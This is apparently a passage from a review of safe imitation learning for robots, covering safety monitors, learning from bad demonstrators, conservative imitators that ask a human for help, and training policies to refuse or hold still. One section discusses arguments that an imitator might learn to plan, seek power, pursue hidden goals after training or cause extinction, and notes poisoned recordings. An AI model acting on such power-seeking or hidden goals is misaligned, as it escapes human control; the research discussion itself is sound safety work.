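It is less clear how much warning the monitor gives, because Ahmed and Begum report two different averages. Their project page and an appendix to the paper give about 23 milliseconds between detecting an unsafe state and failure, but elsewhere the paper gives 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds. The robot could change its action several times in 410 milliseconds. In 23 milliseconds it might not be able to change it at all, because that is less than half the interval between two actions, and the robot updates the three scores only every 100 milliseconds.

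Ahmed and Begum call their safe set "empirical" because the robot has only a network's estimate of the true *Q*. If the true *Q* were known, a value of zero or more would guarantee success. The estimate is reliable only in conditions like those in the simulated runs, and even in tests it rated 0.84% of unsafe states as safe. The simulation also modelled contact too favourably, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm. The estimate becomes unreliable beyond the tested displacements of 5 centimetres and 30 degrees.

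The cap on how fast *Q* can change doesn't fix this. Geiger and Straehle derived their cap from the physics of a car, so they could prove that untested actions near a safe one were also safe. Ahmed and Begum impose theirs on the network, which keeps the score smooth, but a smooth score can still be wrong over a large region. Moreover, all three scores concern the target object, and success means finishing the task, so a run in which the arm fetched the sweet but bumped a bystander could count as safe.

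### Learning from bad demonstrators

Other researchers train the policy itself on examples of actions to avoid. The agent then needs no separate monitor while it runs, but nothing warns it if it meets a danger that the training didn't cover.

Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, trained demonstrators to walk into lava in simple grid worlds. A second agent observed where they went, without being told which actions they took or why. It then learned by trial and error to reach a goal, with a bonus for spending its time in different places from the demonstrators. The bonus is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

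*D* = sum over places of *d*(agent) × log[*d*(agent) / *d*(demonstrator)],

where *d* is the share of time spent in a place. Suppose a demonstrator spends 90% of its time in a room with lava and 10% in a corridor. An agent that does the same has a divergence of 0. If it divides its time equally the divergence is 0.51, and if it spends 90% of its time in the corridor it is 1.76.

The trained agents kept one cell further from the lava. On one map, the method cut the training needed to reach 85% success from 972,000 frames to 304,000, but on another it raised it from 27,000 to 37,000. Estimating the divergence is impractical when the agent has only a camera's view, so for 3D worlds the researchers used a different bonus, which is larger for views that are rare in the demonstrator's recordings. With this bonus, an agent learned to keep to the pavement after a bad demonstrator had walked in the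 street. Venuto and colleagues warn that these 3D results depend on the random starting conditions.

Both bonuses discourage everything the demonstrator did, even harmless actions. If the demonstrator is a reckless driver, they also discourage the agent from stopping at petrol stations and using the motorway. Venuto and colleagues found that their agent sometimes had to follow the demonstrator for a while to reach its goal, so they had to tune the strength of the bonus.

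Good demonstrations can help to separate the reckless parts from the ordinary ones. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, train a policy on both kinds by minimising

*D*(agent, good) − α × *D*(agent, bad),

where *D* now compares how often each one takes each action in each situation, and α sets the weight of the bad examples. When α is 1, this amounts to rewarding each action by log(good/bad), the logarithm of how much more common it is in the good recordings. An action that is four times as common there earns about 1.4, and an unsafe lane change that is four times as common in the bad recordings loses 1.4. Stopping for petrol earns nothing if both kinds of driver do it equally often.

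Hoang and colleagues prove that the problem is convex when α is at most 1, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Both divergences contain the same convex term, the sum of *d* × log *d* for the agent. Subtracting α times the second divergence leaves 1 − α times that term, and everything else is linear in *d*. If α is above 1, the objective becomes concave, and the push away from bad examples can outweigh the pull towards good ones.

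Labels are also a difficulty, because people may know that a recording is dangerous without having marked when the danger arose. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses multiple instance learning to predict which situations and actions are risky. This family of methods learns about single items from labels on whole groups.

Their later method, OSIL, doesn't even need a clean set of good recordings. It starts with a large collection in which the agent does the task well but with varying degrees of danger, and adds a small set that people have marked as bad. A network assigns each action a cost between 0 and 1, and training pushes the total cost of a bad recording above that of an ordinary one. If the totals are *C*(bad) and *C*(ordinary), the predicted probability that the bad one is worse is

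exp *C*(bad) / [exp *C*(bad) + exp *C*(ordinary)].

With totals of 3 and 1, it is 88%. Some of the ordinary recordings are also dangerous, but the comparison only has to be right on average.

The policy then learns by behaviour cloning with a penalty for the expected future cost of its actions. Plain behaviour cloning has no term for consequences. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL beat the best rival method by a factor of nearly 2.8 in six simulated tasks. When they cut the number of bad recordings from 50 to 5 in one task, OSIL's results gradually got worse but stayed better than the rivals'.

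These tasks involved speed limits, collisions and hazardous areas, whose costs all have a known formula. The researchers hid those costs from the learner, then used them to measure its safety. That is a sensible way to test the method, but the argument for learned avoidance depends on harms that nobody can write a formula for, and these experiments don't include any.

### Stopping outside the expert's territory

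An agent can also do without bad examples by stopping in any situation that an expert never visits. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa built an automatic emergency stop of this kind in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019). It needs a record of the situations the expert visits, which a video can supply, but not of the expert's actions.

The researchers estimate the probability that the expert visits each situation during a task. They then remove the rarest situations, keeping the total probability of those removed at or below an allowance, ξ. The remaining situations form the support set, and leaving it triggers the stop. If the reward is at most 1 per step and the task has *H* steps, the best policy inside the set earns at most ξ*H* less than the expert. With 100 steps and an allowance of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the set includes every situation the expert visits, there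 is no loss.

This assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. Ainsworth and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for estimation error, but it is very pessimistic. On a map with 16 positions, their formula requires about 295,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the error adds no more than 0.05 to the allowance. As few as ten were enough in their experiment on a slippery frozen lake.

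Ainsworth and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up learning. During training, the stop ends the attempt and the agent starts again. On the frozen lake, the agent learned far faster with half of the positions removed and did almost as well in the end. In another test, a simulated cheetah sometimes learned to flip over and scoot along instead of running. Simple upper and lower bounds taken from good runs prevented this.

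A robot in a kitchen can't start again so easily, and when it leaves the support set it still has to do something with the hot pan in its hand. It may also stop for harmless novelties, such as a new tablecloth. It would be worse for the robot to carry on in a situation that is familiar but dangerous. If the support set covered only body postures, the G1's kick would have been inside it, because the man had just made the same kick. The set would also have to account for where people are standing.

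### Telling a disaster from a nuisance

To apply a stopping rule, the agent must estimate how bad a harm would be (*H*) as well as how likely it is. If the agent underestimates *H* by a factor of ten, its threshold *S*/*H* is ten times too high. Learning *H* from demonstrations is difficult because an expert may behave the same way whether an outcome is catastrophic or merely unwanted.

Suppose an expert can walk along the edge of a cliff, with a 10% risk of falling, or take a safe detour. The detour is better whenever a fall is more than 10 times as bad as the detour. An expert who takes it may think a fall is 20 times as bad or 20,000 times as bad, and more recordings of the detour won't show which. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that this makes it hard for a robot to distinguish injuring a person from a minor mishap.

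Hanslope and Aitchison's remedy is to measure how careful the expert is. Robot operators may slow down near a bystander, and young animals learn to fear a predator from their parents' reactions without seeing an attack. Hanslope and Aitchison model this in a four-by-six grid world with a cliff along one side. The player chooses a direction and a level of care, *c*. Each extra level carries a larger penalty, but the player moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−*c*), so each level halves the risk of a slip.

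We can then infer roughly how bad the expert thinks a fall is from the level of care they choose. Suppose for simplicity that every slip is a fall, that a fall causes a loss of *L* and that each level of care adds a loss of 1. Going from level *c* − 1 to level *c* reduces the expected loss from falling by *L*/2^*c*, so the expert does it only if *L* is at least 2^*c*. If they stop there, *L* is at most 2^(*c*+1). An expert who chooses level 3 must think that a fall causes a loss of between 8 and 16. For level 10, the range is 1,024 to 2,048.

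As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison used a method that ignores care but would recover the right costs with unlimited data. After 10,000 computer-generated runs, it had found the cliff but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. With care included, 100 computer-generated runs were enough to capture how severe the penalty was. Ten runs played by one of the researchers were also enough, although the estimates varied considerably.

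This is a small demonstration, and the player signalled the level of care by holding down a key. A robot would have to infer it from something like the speed of a person's movements, as Hanslope and Aitchison suggest for future work. People also slow down because they are tired or new to a task, and the robot could mistake that for a sign of danger.

A bigger problem for an imitator is that demonstrators are careful only around dangers they know about. The man in the motion-capture suit had no reason to kick carefully, because nobody was within reach of his own foot. A robot that judged danger by how carefully he moved would have treated kicking as safe.

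## Third position: stop and ask the demonstrator

A robot that has never encountered a toddler behind a fridge door can't predict what closing the door would do. But it may detect that it is uncertain what its demonstrator would do next, and it can then stop and let the demonstrator decide. This requires only a measure of the agent's uncertainty about one person's behaviour, not a list of harms or recordings of accidents. If the demonstrator is careful, the agent benefits from that care even in situations no engineer thought of.

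### The conservative imitator

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with proofs. In earlier theory, the imitator could start again after each attempt, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator never resets. It starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator and learns while it acts.

The imitator keeps a large collection of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every possible action. Each model's weight rises or falls depending on how well it predicted the demonstrator's past choices. At every step the imitator ranks the models by weight and discards the implausible ones, keeping a model only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second model has 22% of the combined weight of the top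 two, so the imitator keeps it. The third has 8% of the combined weight of the top three, and the fourth has 2% of the combined weight of all four, so the imitator discards both. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any surviving model assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action, and the imitator uses that choice to update the weights.

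If both models had predicted 0.5 and 0.5, no probability would be left over for asking, and the imitator would choose at random, as the demonstrator does. So the imitator asks when its models disagree, not merely because the demonstrator's behaviour varies. If even one surviving model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if it becomes clear that the choices no longer fit their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Since clients needed a restaurant in only three steps out of eight, it asked about 4% of the times there was something to decide. It also took over from the agent slowly. In one run, the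 agent chose a certain combination of features for one client 22% of the time, but after 1,000 steps the imitator would choose it unaided only 11% of the time.

### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. If that model starts with weight *w*, the probability that it is never discarded is at least 1 − α/*w*. For example, if *w* is 1% and α is 0.01%, the probability is at least 99%.

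The first main result limits the questions. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and *A* the number of possible actions. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ *A* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

The right-hand side is finite even if the agent runs forever, so θ must shrink towards zero. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop asking altogether.

The other main result concerns bad events. It also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Let *p* be the probability that a certain event would happen within *t* steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time, and let *s* be the right-hand side of the formula above. If we leave out a small correction, the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the right model survives, is at most

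*t*²*s* / [log(*t*²*s* / 27*p*)]³.

As *p* approaches zero, so does this bound. An event that would be extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts therefore stays unlikely when the imitator acts, and nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad or how bad they are. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters most for the worst events. A rise from 1% to 2% is tolerable for many mishaps, but a rise from one in a billion to 1% is alarming, because people may have had a good reason for keeping the event so rare.

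The actual bounds are much less reassuring than the principle. With two possible actions, *w* at 1% and α at 0.01% as before, the bound on a bad event over 1,000 steps drops below 100% only if *p* is smaller than about 1 in 10^7,000,000. The limit on questions is just as loose. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second could have a 10% chance of asking at each one for more than seven billion years without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better bound exists. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations, which would usually raise *w*. In the simulated travel agent example, the imitator did far better than its worst case, but that doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere.

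They also concede that assuming an exactly right model is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They hope that if the closest available model rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they haven't proved this.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference, which the conservative imitator uses to update its weights, because it is often too slow to compute in complex environments. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the demonstrator, whom they call a mentor, for help. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving every round is the product of these payoffs, so an agent with a payoff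 of 0.999 in each round has a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. The agent therefore has to keep its total risk small, not just its average risk.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we learn only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was, so it has to rely on similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using the mentor's action from situation *x′* in situation *x* changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

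Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, a line of situations might be divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the next section. The other action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle of the section, falling to zero at its edges. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 100 times has to guess in at least 9,900 sections. It guesses wrong about half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving the whole run is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

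This example works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when there is a pattern, meaning that the set of policies the mentor might follow has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of actions. The situations must also not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose them freely, the set needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement.

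Their algorithm has two parts. The first weights the possible policies, updates the weights by asking the mentor occasional random questions, and proposes an action, which keeps mistakes rare. The second checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. This limits the harm from each mistake, because a wrong action is nearly safe if the mentor took it in a similar situation. The longer the planned run, the stricter the check. Both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as the run gets longer.

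In that model, the agent is scored against the mentor in the same situations, even if the agent's earlier choices led to them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove this limitation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe a choice between two doors, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. An agent that can't ask has no way to tell them apart, and once it is in hell, it does as well as anyone could there. The new theorem compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have chosen the other door. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward still approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking.

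The rate of questions falls very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If we ignore the constants in the formula, an agent with a million steps would ask in about 3% of them when one number is enough, 53% when it takes 10 and 93% when it takes 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has, and a mentor who is always available. They suggest recordings made in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

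### Calling the expert in practice

Roboticists were asking demonstrators for help long before these theorems. In DAgger, the demonstrator labels the situations that the learner reaches, but the learner can stay in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues warned in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that leaving the learner in control is less safe and probably makes the labels worse, because the learner doesn't respond to people's corrections as they expect. In their version, a person watches the learner and takes over when they think it necessary.

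That takes constant attention, so other researchers made the robot decide when to call. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes two earlier methods. SafeDAgger (2017) used a learned safety predictor, and EnsembleDAgger (2019) trained several imitators and treated their disagreement as a signal to call. An ensemble is a rough substitute for Cohen and colleagues' collection of models, but nothing guarantees that any of its members is right. ThriftyDAgger calls when it estimates that a situation is unfamiliar or the task is likely to fail, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it works only as well as those two estimates. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network to predict when a person would step in, so the robot calls less often as its actions become more like the person's.

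*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tests a system on a pair of real robot arms. The system compares the camera images and the proposed action chunk with a memory of successful runs. If either differs too much from the memory twice in a row, an operator takes over. The policy keeps making predictions in the background and regains control once they match the memory again. The operator's corrections then become training data.

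Over seven tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, the policy's average success rate without help rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of corrections. When the operator decided when to take over and hand back control, the success rate reached 68.6%, and the operator was in control for 180 seconds per task instead of 123. Ten extra full demonstrations per task raised the success rate to 56.0%.

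Tang and Zhi also tested the handovers by moving a box 5 centimetres during a task. Their system called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal runs. Their adaptation of an older method, LazyDAgger, caught 40% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 80% of the normal runs. Ten out of ten is encouraging, but a system that misses about a quarter of failures could produce the same result. A call also counted as valid up to three seconds after the robot had failed to grasp the lid. That is early enough for packing a box, but too late if the robot is about to kick a man standing in front of it, because the call has to come before the kick.

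The best moment to call also depends on what the call is for. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted corrections that teach the policy as much as possible. If the expert takes over too early, much of the recording shows things the robot could already do, and if too late, the recording starts after the mistake. In a simulated drawer task, policies trained on the same number of expert actions succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

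Zhao and colleagues' robot calls the expert when the signals inside its vision-language-action (VLA) model differ too much from those in successful demonstrations, and it adjusts the threshold after each call. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so the robot lowers the threshold. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, it raises the threshold. The method gave the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. In these simulations, a program stood in for the human expert, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could complete the task from wherever it took over.

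This is a good way to collect training data, but it may be a bad way to prevent injuries. In the drawer task, an immediate takeover would have been the most cautious choice, but it taught the policy least. The threshold also drops only after a late call, so a robot working around people might have to hurt or nearly hurt someone before it learned to call earlier. Thresholds are a problem for every kind of monitor, but a designer who uses the same one to collect data and prevent injuries has to decide which matters more.

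### When the demonstrator is the danger

Both theories compare the agent with the person it asks. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

Real mentors can fall well short of this. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The tasks involved no danger, and people may be more reliable when somebody is about to get hurt. But a robot that defers to such a person will quite often replace a good action with a worse one.

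Asking would not have prevented the groin kick. The G1 copied the man live, so in effect he was already choosing every action, and a conservative imitator that asked him at every step would have done the same thing. If the G1 had instead learned from hours of his shadow-boxing, its models would all have correctly predicted the kick, so it would have had little or no probability of asking. But the man didn't consider where the robot's foot would land. Asking wouldn't help with doctored recordings either, because an imitator can learn to predict them very well.

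The demonstrator also has to answer in time. In both theories the answer arrives within the same step, which is 50 milliseconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second. If a person needs two seconds to look up and take the controls, the robot has to make 40 decisions in the meantime, and those have to be safe too.

### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

Some researchers worry that an imitator could become dangerous by learning to plan, even if it copies a careful demonstrator very well. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that the best way to predict human decisions is to reproduce the process behind them, which includes planning. The copy won't be exact. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no time limit. Such a planner might seek power or resources because they help with almost any long-term goal.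 Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He noted that the copying errors might be harmless, and that designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) disagree in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took over the world and allowed human extinction would therefore be imitating humans very badly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

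They reconstruct Krueger's argument as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might choose the first. They reply that a model has to explain all its data, and it would be odd if the simplest explanation were that people behave normally in most situations but plan perfectly in a few. Even very diligent human work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to guarantee success. If a small change to a model would make it predict people better, training will tend to make that change.

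The last reply bears most directly on Krueger's example, but it works only if the recordings show how far ahead the person is planning. Someone tidying a kitchen may do exactly the same things whether they are planning an hour or a century ahead, in which case recordings of tidying would not correct a learner that had settled on a century. Cohen and Hutter could answer that sufficiently varied recordings would include situations where the two kinds of planner behave differently. That seems plausible for ordinary life, but no recording shows what a person would do with far more power than anyone has ever had.

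A related worry is that a planner inside the network could imitate people during training and pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, such a planner would have nothing useful to do except approve the output of the part that imitates people. A planner that always approves doesn't make the predictions more accurate, so training should gradually remove it or put it to another use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on how the network is built.

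The conservative imitator offers some protection even if Krueger is right. It can keep both a model that plans an hour ahead and one that plans a century ahead if both have predicted the demonstrator well. As soon as the two predict different actions, the imitator is likely to ask the demonstrator. This again requires the collection to include the right model. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser harms such as kicking bystanders, however many are kicked.

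It also covers only pure imitators. Developers of language models usually start with an imitator of human text and then train it to earn rewards, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may fail to restrain the system. In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor gives some probability to many strange actions because it can't rule them out. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1%, the standard penalty for always choosing it is log 100, or about 4.6, and a large enough reward outweighs that. The paper proposes replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. An action would then have zero probability if any surviving model gave it zero probability, and the penalty for taking it would be infinite.

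## Fourth position: train the policy itself to stop

The first three positions all need something besides the policy, such as a filter that measures distances, a second network that scores actions or a demonstrator who answers within 50 milliseconds. Supporters of the fourth position treat holding still as one more action that a policy can copy. If the recordings contain examples of when to hold still, the policy can stop without a separate monitor. This adds almost no computation time when the robot runs. Liu and colleagues measured about 58 milliseconds to produce a chunk of eight actions, both before and after they trained a policy to stop.

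How a trained policy stops can also depend on the robot's current state. The policy already receives camera images and the gripper's position, so it can learn to keep its grip if it is holding a glass and to wait with an open gripper if it isn't. However, a robot that always executes whole action chunks can't stop partway through one.

### Policies that never hold still

Robots don't learn to do nothing from ordinary recordings, because each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and engineers often delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained policies in a simulated kitchen that offered ten possible tasks. When given an empty instruction, all six started moving in every one of 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes.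 The sixth almost always touched the stove.

In two of the policies, the researchers also found that the instruction determined which task the robot did, but not whether it did one. When they asked for something impossible, such as painting the cabinet red, neither policy ever held still, and the two policies completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a robot reached for a bottle of salad dressing that had been removed and closed its gripper on air.

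Jang and colleagues first extended the instruction with a sentence telling the robot not to move if it had no task. This stopped none of the six policies, and one of them lost almost all of its ability to follow real instructions. They then trained a policy to hold still. In 15% of the training examples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and replaced the demonstrated action with no motion. They repeated this training three times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

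Without a real instruction, none of the three resulting policies completed a task in 1,800 episodes, whereas a policy trained on the same recordings without these examples did so about 60% of the time. But the arms drifted, because the policies kept producing small motions that added up over 300 steps. Jang and colleagues count a robot as holding still only if it touches nothing and its arm stays within 5 centimetres. Depending on the instruction, one policy met this standard in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, while another that differed only in its random seed met it in 1% to 57%.

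The policies had also learned very little about when to stay still. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three moved every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They seem to have learned to recognise a missing instruction but not to check whether an instruction can be carried out.

A simple check outside the policy was more reliable at keeping the arm still. The check compares the policy's first action chunk for the given instruction with its first chunk for an empty instruction, and holds the arm if the two are nearly the same. For five of the six policies, it stopped at least 96% of episodes without a real instruction and wrongly stopped at most 5% of episodes with one. For the sixth, it wrongly stopped 22% of episodes with a real instruction.

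### Safe and dangerous versions of the same motion

A dangerous instruction can look just like an ordinary one and may require the same motion. *HazardArena* tests whether a policy can tell the difference, using pairs of scenes in which one is safe and the other dangerous. It trained four VLAs on only the safe scenes and then tested them on both. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

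A clumsy robot can fail at a dangerous task by luck, so the benchmark also records whether the robot reaches a point where harm is imminent, such as holding a fork right next to a socket. π0 reached that point in 61% of the dangerous episodes. In a task involving an electrical outlet, a policy called NORA completed the dangerous version less often than another policy, VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but reached the point of imminent harm more often (62% against 46%). NORA's lower completion rate therefore did not mean it was safer.

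The researchers then taught the policies to refuse. Planning software generated recordings in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the object and returns to its resting position before harm is imminent. The researchers mixed these recordings with an equal number of safe demonstrations. π0's completion rate on dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%, and its rate of reaching the critical point fell from 61% to 6%. Its success on safe tasks didn't change.

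The results on a real robot arm were even better. Across five types of task, with 100 trials of each dangerous instruction, the arm completed the dangerous version an average of 39.6% of the time before refusal training and 0.4% after. Its success rate on the safe versions rose slightly, from 46.0% to 47.4%. The arm handed a dangerous object to a baby mannequin in 82% of trials before the training and in none afterwards.

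As an alternative, the researchers left the policy unchanged and had a separate vision-language model judge each scene while the robot ran. The judge caught an average of 77% of dangerous scenes across seven types of hazard, but none of those where the robot would damage or lose someone's property, for instance by throwing a ring in the bin. It was also slow, at about three seconds per judgement. Refusal training reduced the number of trials in which the real arm threw away valuables from 41 in 100 to none. Training can therefore cover a hazard that a general-purpose judge misses, if someone has already identified that hazard.

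It is less clear whether the policies learned to recognise danger. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions look and sound very similar, such as what to hand to a baby. The policies refused much more reliably when an outlet or a stove indicated the danger. The refusal recordings also came from the same family of scenarios as the tests, so the low failure rates may not carry over to new kinds of hazard.

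### Stopping a task that is already under way

A policy that refuses a task at the start may never have learned what to do halfway through. Liu and colleagues test this by letting an unmodified policy begin a prohibited task, then passing control to a policy trained not to do it. The early takeover comes ten steps after the gripper first starts to close, and the mid-task takeover comes halfway between that point and completion.

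The test exposed two kinds of failure. One policy, trained on recordings of returning to a resting position as in *HazardArena*, never turned on a forbidden stove when it controlled the robot from the start. But it did so in 97.5% of episodes after an early takeover and in every episode after a mid-task takeover. In a task where the robot was not supposed to put a wine bottle on a rack, the same training method prevented every placement, which would be a perfect score on a test that counted only completed tasks. But in 65% of mid-task takeovers, the robot dropped the bottle or made something else fall.

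Liu and colleagues propose a method called State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI). Before any training, they check that holding still is a suitable fallback for the task by having a script take over from the original policy partway through and stop the robot from moving. If the task gets finished anyway or an object falls, they don't use SAFI for that task.

They then relabel recordings of the prohibited task, keeping the images and the instruction but replacing the actions. Each of the eight actions in a chunk has six numbers for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. They set the six motion numbers to zero and use the chunk's first gripper command for all eight actions. If the robot in the recording was gripping a bottle, the new target is to keep gripping it. They relabel the whole recording, so the policy gets examples of stopping at every stage of the task.

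Finally, they train the policy on these examples together with ordinary recordings of permitted tasks. Let ℓ be the average absolute difference between two chunks over all 56 numbers. The two losses are

*L*(fallback) = average of ℓ(policy's chunk, holding chunk) over the prohibited recordings,

*L*(retain) = average of ℓ(policy's chunk, demonstrated chunk) over the permitted recordings,

and training minimises their sum, *L*(fallback) + *L*(retain). The first loss teaches the robot to hold still during the prohibited task, and the second preserves its other skills.

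Both losses weight all 56 numbers equally, although some matter much more than others. Suppose the commands to open and close the gripper differ by 1. A policy that wrongly opens the gripper in one action and gets everything else right has a loss of 1/56, or about 0.018, but it may drop the bottle.

Liu and colleagues tested SAFI on 11 prohibited tasks from three simulated suites, using the VLA OpenVLA-OFT. Most of the methods they compared it with come from research on removing learned information from language models. The last column of the table shows how often a robot spent at least 5% of its steps commanding movements at or beyond the controller's limit.

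| Method | Finished the prohibited task after takeover | Physical incidents | Excessive commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Increase the copying error on the prohibited task (GA) | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100.0% |
| The same, plus practice on permitted tasks (GradDiff) | 11.7% | 27.5% | 99.4% |
| Treat prohibited actions as rejected examples, plus practice (NPO-RT) | 31.9% | 19.9% | 46.9% |
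| Scramble the network's internal signals during the prohibited task (RMU) | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Edit parts of the network in stages (VLA-Forget) | 30.9% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| Return to a resting position (refusal training) | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Hold still (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first rival method, GA, pushes the policy away from the demonstrated actions without giving it anything else to do. The robot then often leaves the task unfinished but makes violent movements in every episode. SAFI gives the policy a specific alternative. It also preserved the robot's other skills, with success rates of 93.1% to 96.9% on permitted tasks in the three suites, compared with 94.2% to 99.2% for the original policy.

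The reduction in physical incidents from 12.1% to zero is less impressive than it looks. Most of the original policy's incidents occurred while it was putting groceries in a basket, and in every one of those episodes the item ended up touching the basket, so many of these "drops" were probably items falling in as intended. The comparison with the rival methods is more informative, because some of them dropped objects without finishing the task.

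Two experiments show that SAFI needs both of its training losses. Without the fallback loss, the policy finished the prohibited task in 99.7% of takeovers in one suite and 100% in another. Without the loss for permitted tasks, the policy almost never finished the prohibited task, but it couldn't do any of the permitted ones either.

The results also depend on which parts of the recordings provide the examples of stopping. When Liu and colleagues used only the part before the gripper first closes, the policy still refused from the start, but it finished the task after 100% and 98.7% of takeovers in the two suites. When they spread the same number of examples over whole recordings, it finished after 0.6% of takeovers in both suites. DAgger is based on the same principle, that a policy needs training examples from the situations it will actually reach.

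Nearly all of SAFI's remaining failures came from one task, in which the robot had to lift a bowl from between a plate and a small dish and put it on the plate. The policy finished this task in 27.5% of mid-task takeovers. When the researchers doubled the time to 440 actions (22 seconds), the figure rose to 37.5%, and by the end the gripper was touching the bowl in only 32.5% of episodes. The scripted hold never lost its grip. SAFI therefore holds still slightly less well than a command an engineer could write in one line, but its training adds the ability to choose when to hold. An engineer might combine these advantages by training the policy to output a stop signal and leaving the holding to a script.

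SAFI also worked against doctored recordings. Liu and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from an attacker's recordings to move a certain box to a certain place, which it did in 87.5% of takeovers. SAFI reduced this to zero, and the policy still completed 96% of its ordinary tasks. But someone must first identify the doctored recordings, just as they must supply recordings of any other task SAFI is supposed to prohibit.

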